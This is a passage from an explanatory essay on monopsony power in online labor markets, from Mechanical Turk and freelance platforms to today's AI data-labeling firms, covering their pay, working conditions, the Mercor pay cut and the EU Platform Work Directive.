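Even if every requester had maximized profit, only the lowest of the Mechanical Turk estimates would imply that workers received less than a fifth of the value of their work, though all of them would imply about half or less. Not all experiments find elasticities this low. Omberg (2023) posted identical restaurant jobs at different wages in similar areas and found elasticities between 11.6 and 20.9, which imply that new employees earn 92 to 95 percent of what they produce.

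### Freelancers who name their own price

A study of another online labor market seems to contradict the claim. Stanton and Thomas (2025), in *Who Benefits from Online Gig Economy Platforms?*, analyzed about 170,000 hourly jobs posted between 2008 and 2010 on a large platform for freelance work, such as web development and administrative support. They estimated that each hour of work created $4.24 of surplus, the combined gain to both sides from making the deal, and that workers received $1.97 of it, or 46 percent.

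On average, workers asked for 28 percent more than their costs, despite fierce competition. In a typical month, about 16,600 people applied for 5,600 jobs, and only 1,100 of them got one. But the average employer considered just 18 applicants before deciding and saw them as quite different from each other, so a worker who made it into that small group could ask for more than the minimum they would accept.

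The freelance platform differs from Mechanical Turk mainly in who sets the price. Freelance workers bid an hourly wage and the employer chose among the bids, whereas on Mechanical Turk the requester posted a price and workers chose among the HITs. In both markets, the side that chose looked at only a few options and didn't treat them as interchangeable. That gives power to the side that sets the price, which was the worker on the freelance platform and the requester on Mechanical Turk. Stanton and Thomas note that markets for microtasks work differently, and cite the Mechanical Turk study as an example.

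The percentages also measure different things. Stanton and Thomas measure the workers' share of the surplus, which excludes the workers' costs, while Dube and colleagues compare pay with the full value of the work. In the earlier example of a task worth 22 cents that pays 2 cents, the requester gains 20 cents. If the elasticity is also 0.1 at lower rates of pay, most workers would have accepted far less than 2 cents, so they gain about 1.8 cents on average. Their share of the surplus is then 8 percent, compared with 46 percent on the freelance platform. When pay is instead compared with the full value of the work, the averages that Stanton and Thomas report imply that freelancers earned very roughly three-quarters of what employers were willing to pay. The gap between the two markets is therefore large on either measure.

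Both studies had to assume that whoever set the price did so optimally. Stanton and Thomas could not see freelancers' costs, so they inferred them from the bids, much as Dube and colleagues inferred the value of a task from its pay. Stanton and Thomas's estimate of the workers' share also rose, from about 40 percent in their 2021 version to 46 percent. But they checked the assumption of optimal pricing by surveying 113 freelancers in 2023, who reported asking for 23 to 38 percent more than their costs, depending on how the question defined costs. Dube and colleagues had no survey asking requesters how much more they would have been willing to pay.

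## What does the result imply for people who label data for AI?

In his 2018 interview with Good Authority, Naidu called Mechanical Turk "absolutely essential" for machine learning and said its workers had helped fuel the "AI Revolution." His example was a program that learns to tell cats from dogs in photos, which requires someone to first label a large set of photos correctly.

Low pay for this work makes labels cheap, but it may also hurt AI developers. Dube and colleagues note in their conclusion that monopsony may leave machine learning with samples that are too small and of poor quality, a point they credit to Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues. They give no data on this, but it follows from the cost of hiring.

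### Why cheap labels can mean too few labels

Suppose a requester pays 5 cents per label and gets 1,000 labels a day, for $50. At an elasticity of 0.1, getting 1 percent more labels takes 10 percent more pay, so 1,010 labels at 5.5 cents cost $55.55. The ten extra labels cost $5.55, or about 55 cents each, which is about 11 times the original 5 cents. This matches the formula 1 + 1/η, where η is the elasticity. Only 55 cents of the $5.55 pays for the new labels, and the other $5 is a raise for people who would have worked for 5 cents anyway.

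The requester therefore won't buy an extra label worth 30 cents to it, even though someone would have made it for 5.5 cents. Quality can suffer too, because requesters often catch mistakes by having several people label the same image and taking the majority answer. If each person is right 80 percent of the time and their mistakes are independent, a majority of three is right 90 percent of the time and a majority of five 94 percent. A requester facing an elevenfold cost for extra labels has good reason to buy only one per image.

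The argument works best when a requester needs the labels soon, since one with no deadline could simply wait for a batch to fill.

### From an open list to labeling firms

In late August 2026, Amazon announced that Mechanical Turk would close on September 30. Kauffman (2026), in *Mechanical Turk is Closing. The Workers Who Built AI Are Still Here*, writes that the site once had more than 500,000 registered workers in over 200 countries. Kauffman found the site in 2015, relied on it as a full-time job and later organized its workers. Only a fraction of users saw Amazon's notice, and most of the workers Kauffman encountered heard the news from each other.

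AI developers such as Meta and OpenAI now hire firms like Scale AI, Surge AI and Mercor, which recruit workers, screen them and assign them to projects. Much of the work is comparing chatbot answers, writing examples of good ones or trying to make a model fail, and some of it requires professional training. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) reports that recruiters were advertising $400 an hour for attorneys. The median rate on a job board that tracks these firms was $50 an hour in December 2026, according to AITraining.jobs' *AI Training Jobs & Remote AI Trainer Jobs* (2026).

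An advertised rate is a poor guide to a worker's income because it doesn't show how many hours of work there will be. Business Insider's *An AI startup powering Meta and OpenAI cut thousands of workers* reports that Mercor, in figures from fall 2025, said it managed over 30,000 contractors and paid them over $1.5 million a day, or about $50 each. Its chief executive, Brendan Foody, put average pay at $95 an hour, and pay at Scale and Surge at about $30. At $95, the average contractor would have worked about half an hour a day. Either many of them had almost no work, or the $95 isn't an average over hours worked.

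Some people earn a good living from this work. In a passage that Longreads quotes, a playwright told the journalist Josh Dzieza of earning $10,000 a month. Dzieza adds that each gig lasts only until machines can imitate the skill it pays for.

### Do the new firms have the same power?

The simple monopsony model fit Mechanical Turk well because requesters posted a price and workers could only accept or refuse it. Labeling firms also generally set the rate, but a developer pays the firm, which then pays the worker, sometimes through another company. GlobalLogic, which supplies workers for Google projects, uses at least seven subcontractors. If developers push labeling firms to accept low prices, the worker's pay can be low even though the firm that sets it keeps only a small margin.

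This arrangement would make underpayment easier to measure. Dube and colleagues had to infer a task's value from its pay, but a labeling firm's contracts with clients would show how much revenue an hour of labeling brings in.

There are also far fewer employers. AITraining.jobs tracks 89 platforms, compared with more than 41,000 requesters in the Mechanical Turk data, and many of those platforms work for the same few large developers. Mercor told Business Insider that it worked with six of the "Magnificent Seven" technology companies. Concentration is therefore a more plausible source of employer power than it was on Mechanical Turk. But if workers cared only about pay, even a firm with a tenth of the work would face a labor supply elasticity ten times the whole market's.

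Offers are now easier to compare in one respect, because firms usually advertise an hourly rate, which Mechanical Turk's list never showed. Even so, AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* finds that, for jobs open to US residents, the best-paying platform typically advertises 4.35 times as much as the worst-paying one for the same kind of work. In law, medicine and finance, the median rate is $300 an hour at Surge AI and $24 at Volga Partners.

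Competition would eliminate such gaps if the jobs were identical and workers could move freely between them. But these categories are very broad, and a surgeon checking diagnoses isn't doing the same job as a bookkeeper checking invoices. The comparison also uses the two extremes, which exaggerates the typical difference between platforms. It suggests that workers gain a lot from shopping around, but it can't show how many do.

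Moving to a better-paying firm also takes longer than clicking on another HIT. A worker may have to apply, pass a test and complete training, often without pay, and then wait for a project that might never start. These obstacles make it easier for a firm to keep workers after a pay cut.

Labeling firms also set separate rates by field, project and country, which Mechanical Turk requesters could hardly do in the years of the study. This weakens the argument that firms buy too few labels. A firm that can offer new recruits a higher rate without raising everyone else's no longer pays 11 times the posted price for an extra label. But this doesn't necessarily help the workers. A firm that knew the lowest pay each person would accept could buy every worthwhile label and still keep nearly all the gain. Dube and colleagues thought Amazon's addition of "premium" worker categories might similarly reduce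 the inefficiency while preserving the unequal split.

The elasticity facing these firms is probably well above 0.1. Someone who works 29 hours a week loses $145 a week from a $5 cut in hourly pay, and will notice that much more readily than a 2-cent difference between HITs. At an elasticity of 2, which is typical of other jobs, an extra hour of labeling would cost the firm 1.5 times the wage, compared with 11 times at 0.1. The firm would still have substantial power, but measuring it would require counting how many workers accept different offers, as in the Mechanical Turk experiments.

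### What data workers report

The most detailed figures on working conditions come from *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a study by the Alphabet workers' union AWU-CWA and the advocacy group TechEquity. They surveyed 160 data workers in the United States between April and July 2025 and interviewed 15 of them. Median pay was $15 an hour for 29 paid hours a week, or $22,620 a year. A quarter of those surveyed relied on public assistance.

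Much of the work was unpaid. Two-thirds of workers spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, a quarter spent more than eight, and only 30 percent said they were paid for this time. Someone with 29 paid hours at $15 and eight unpaid hours of waiting earns about $11.75 an hour. More than half received no pay for taking qualification tests. Among independent contractors, 56 percent trained without pay, compared with 10 percent of full-time employees, although the two groups reported nearly the same hourly wage.

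The researchers recruited people through social media and worker networks, after trying out the questionnaire on union members. People with grievances may have been more likely to answer, so the percentages may not hold for data workers in general. The largest groups worked for Telus, GlobalLogic, Scale AI and WeLocalize, which may be why median pay is so far below the rates that job boards advertise for experts. Many, especially those with disabilities or children to look after, also valued the flexible hours and being able to work from home. This gives employers some room to pay less, as workers' tastes for particular tasks do on Mechanical Turk.

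AWU-CWA and TechEquity also cite research on data workers in Kenya, India, Venezuela and the Philippines, who often work for low wages under traumatizing conditions. In AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers*, a British worker did 36 hours of paid work at $15 an hour and 12 hours of unpaid training, which brought his pay down to $11.25 an hour, below the UK minimum wage. In Capital Brief's *'Slap in the face'*, contractors accuse the labeling firm Appen of cutting rates by up to 90 percent, and a North African translator says their pay fell from $24 an hour to $3. These cases don't show how common such low pay is.

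### A pay cut at Mercor

A pay cut in November 2025 was close to a natural test of monopsony power. According to Business Insider, which credits Forbes with breaking the story, Mercor ended a project for Meta called Musen that had employed more than 5,000 people at its peak. It then offered contractors similar work on a new project, Nova, at $16 an hour instead of $21. One person who accepted said that the tasks were the same and that contractors had "wanted to boycott this" but could not afford to. Mercor called the information "inaccurate" without saying which parts, and said it tells workers that projects are temporary.

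If 5,000 people had received the offer, the 24 percent cut would have driven away about 135 of them at an elasticity of 0.1, and about 2,100 at an elasticity of 2. Knowing how many accepted would therefore help show whether the elasticity was low or high, but the report includes only an account from one worker who took the job.

Even a count of the workers who stayed would be hard to interpret. Mercor promised steadier work and higher limits on hours along with the lower rate, so some people may have expected to earn as much per week as before. Other employers were also cutting back. Scale AI had recently shrunk a team of generalist contractors, and Elon Musk's xAI had cut more than 500 labelers. If workers stayed because the whole industry was getting worse, their staying would be little evidence of Mercor's own power.

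### Low pay without monopsony

Many people can do basic labeling, and many of them have poor alternatives. If enough of them want the work, pay can fall to a low level even when employers compete, and still equal the value of what one more worker produces. Each firm would then have no monopsony power, because it would lose its workers if it paid less than its rivals.

The evidence on hardship fits this explanation as well as it fits monopsony. Futurism describes a woman with an Ivy League PhD who was living on food stamps and applied to Mercor for work at $55 an hour, far more than she earned as a cashier and substitute teacher. Her situation helps explain why someone might accept almost any offer from a labeling firm, but it doesn't show whether she would have turned Mercor down if a rival had offered $60.

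Minimum wage increases can help distinguish between the explanations. Kirn Gill II, who rates search results for Telus in Missouri, told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that he earned $14 an hour and expected to lose his job when the state's minimum rose from $13.75 to $15. If Telus faced an elasticity of 0.1 and chose the most profitable wage, his work would be worth $154 an hour to it, and dropping him to avoid paying another dollar an hour would make no sense. If he was right about Telus, his work was probably worth much less than that. This is only one worker's prediction, but data on whether firms left states that raised their minimum wage would be useful evidence.

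Both explanations can be true at once. Poor alternatives lower the pay people will accept, and an employer with monopsony power can then pay them less than their work is worth.

### What could raise pay?

Naidu and his coauthors discussed several remedies, most of them designed for an open marketplace like Mechanical Turk. The simplest was to let workers sort tasks by actual hourly pay, which would raise the elasticity of labor supply if workers had been missing better-paid tasks.

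Amazon had little reason to build a ranking of jobs by pay. Dube and colleagues suggest that its dominance in crowdsourcing let it neglect the design of the market. They add that if requesters were quicker than workers to leave for another site, the most profitable design would favor requesters. Naidu told Good Authority that platforms in general tend to favor employers because employers are harder to find. Job boards now publish hourly rates for many labeling firms, which solves part of the problem. A useful ranking would also count time spent on unpaid tests, training and waiting, which only workers and the firms can report.

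Ratings of requesters can also help workers by showing how often a requester rejects work. If a requester rejects a fifth of the work, a 10-cent HIT pays 8 cents on average, and workers who know this can go elsewhere. Turkopticon supplied such information from outside Amazon's site. It later became a worker-run advocacy group, and Kauffman writes that its organizers met with Amazon staff about mass rejections and faulty account suspensions. A similar service for today's firms would have to overcome the nondisclosure agreements that many data workers sign.

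A pay floor can raise both pay and the number of labels, even if workers are no better informed. Take a HIT that pays 5 cents and is worth 55 cents to the requester. With a floor of 20 cents, the requester can hire more people without giving anyone else a raise, so an extra label costs 20 cents instead of 55. At an elasticity of 0.1, about 15 percent more workers would accept the HIT, and the requester would still gain 35 cents on each label. But if the HIT is worth only 10 cents, the requester will withdraw it. The Russell Sage Foundation's minimum for crowdsourced work is a private floor, but it covers only research the foundation funds.

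In the United States, the minimum wage does not protect independent contractors, so pay floors for data workers depend partly on their employment status. A lawsuit accuses Mercor of misclassifying more than 30,000 workers as contractors (Koo 2026, *AI Startup Misclassified 30K Workers, Suit Says*). Mercor asked the judge to send the case to arbitration (Morse 2026, *AI Startup Says Worker Must Arbitrate Misclassification Suit*). Scale AI agreed to pay $12.5 million to settle similar claims (King & Siegel, *Scale AI Pays $12.5 Million Over Claims It Built Its AI Pipeline*). The settlement does not by itself establish that other labeling firms' workers are employees.

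Collective organization reduces employers' power more directly. A firm can cut pay if only a few workers would leave, but not if all of them would refuse together. It is hard for workers to hold out, as the one who wanted to boycott Mercor's offer found. Naidu also favored worker-owned platforms and gave the example of Alia, a portable benefits system launched by the National Domestic Workers Alliance. He thought such platforms would need unions to survive, because otherwise employers could always find people willing to work for less on a rival site.

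Naidu's most unusual suggestion was a "data strike," in which people withhold their data to make companies pay for it. He treated this as separate from organizing on labor platforms. He had in mind data that people produce without pay and big e-commerce firms profit from. One person withholding data achieves nothing, so he proposed assurance contracts, in which each person's promise to strike takes effect only once enough others have signed. No one would then risk striking alone, but the strikers might still have to give up services they use, and companies could keep using data they already had.

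### The European rules

European Union member states had until December 2, 2026, to write the Platform Work Directive into national law. The directive covers people who work online as well as the delivery riders and taxi drivers that public discussion has focused on. It defines a digital labor platform as a service that organizes paid work by individuals at a client's request, whether online or in a certain place. According to Mondaq's *New EU directive on working through digital labour platforms*, the platform must also use automated systems to monitor the work or make decisions about it. A labeling firm that assigns tasks through software and automatically flags poor performance seems to fit this description.

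The directive presumes that platform workers are employees if the platform controls their work, unless the company proves otherwise. *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) explains that platforms must also tell workers how they use automated systems to evaluate them, and that only a human can decide to suspend or fire someone. The directive doesn't set a rate of pay. Its main effect on pay would come from giving more workers the minimum wage and other employee rights. Platforms must also provide a private channel for workers to communicate and organize, which could help with the collective remedies that Naidu described.

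Very little of this is in force yet. Only four of the 27 member states met the deadline (Stawiska, 2026, *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law*). Italy, Slovakia and Estonia already had laws the day before the deadline. The directive covers workers in the EU, wherever the platform has its headquarters. It therefore protects someone in Milan who labels data for a Californian firm, but not someone in Nairobi who labels data for a French one.
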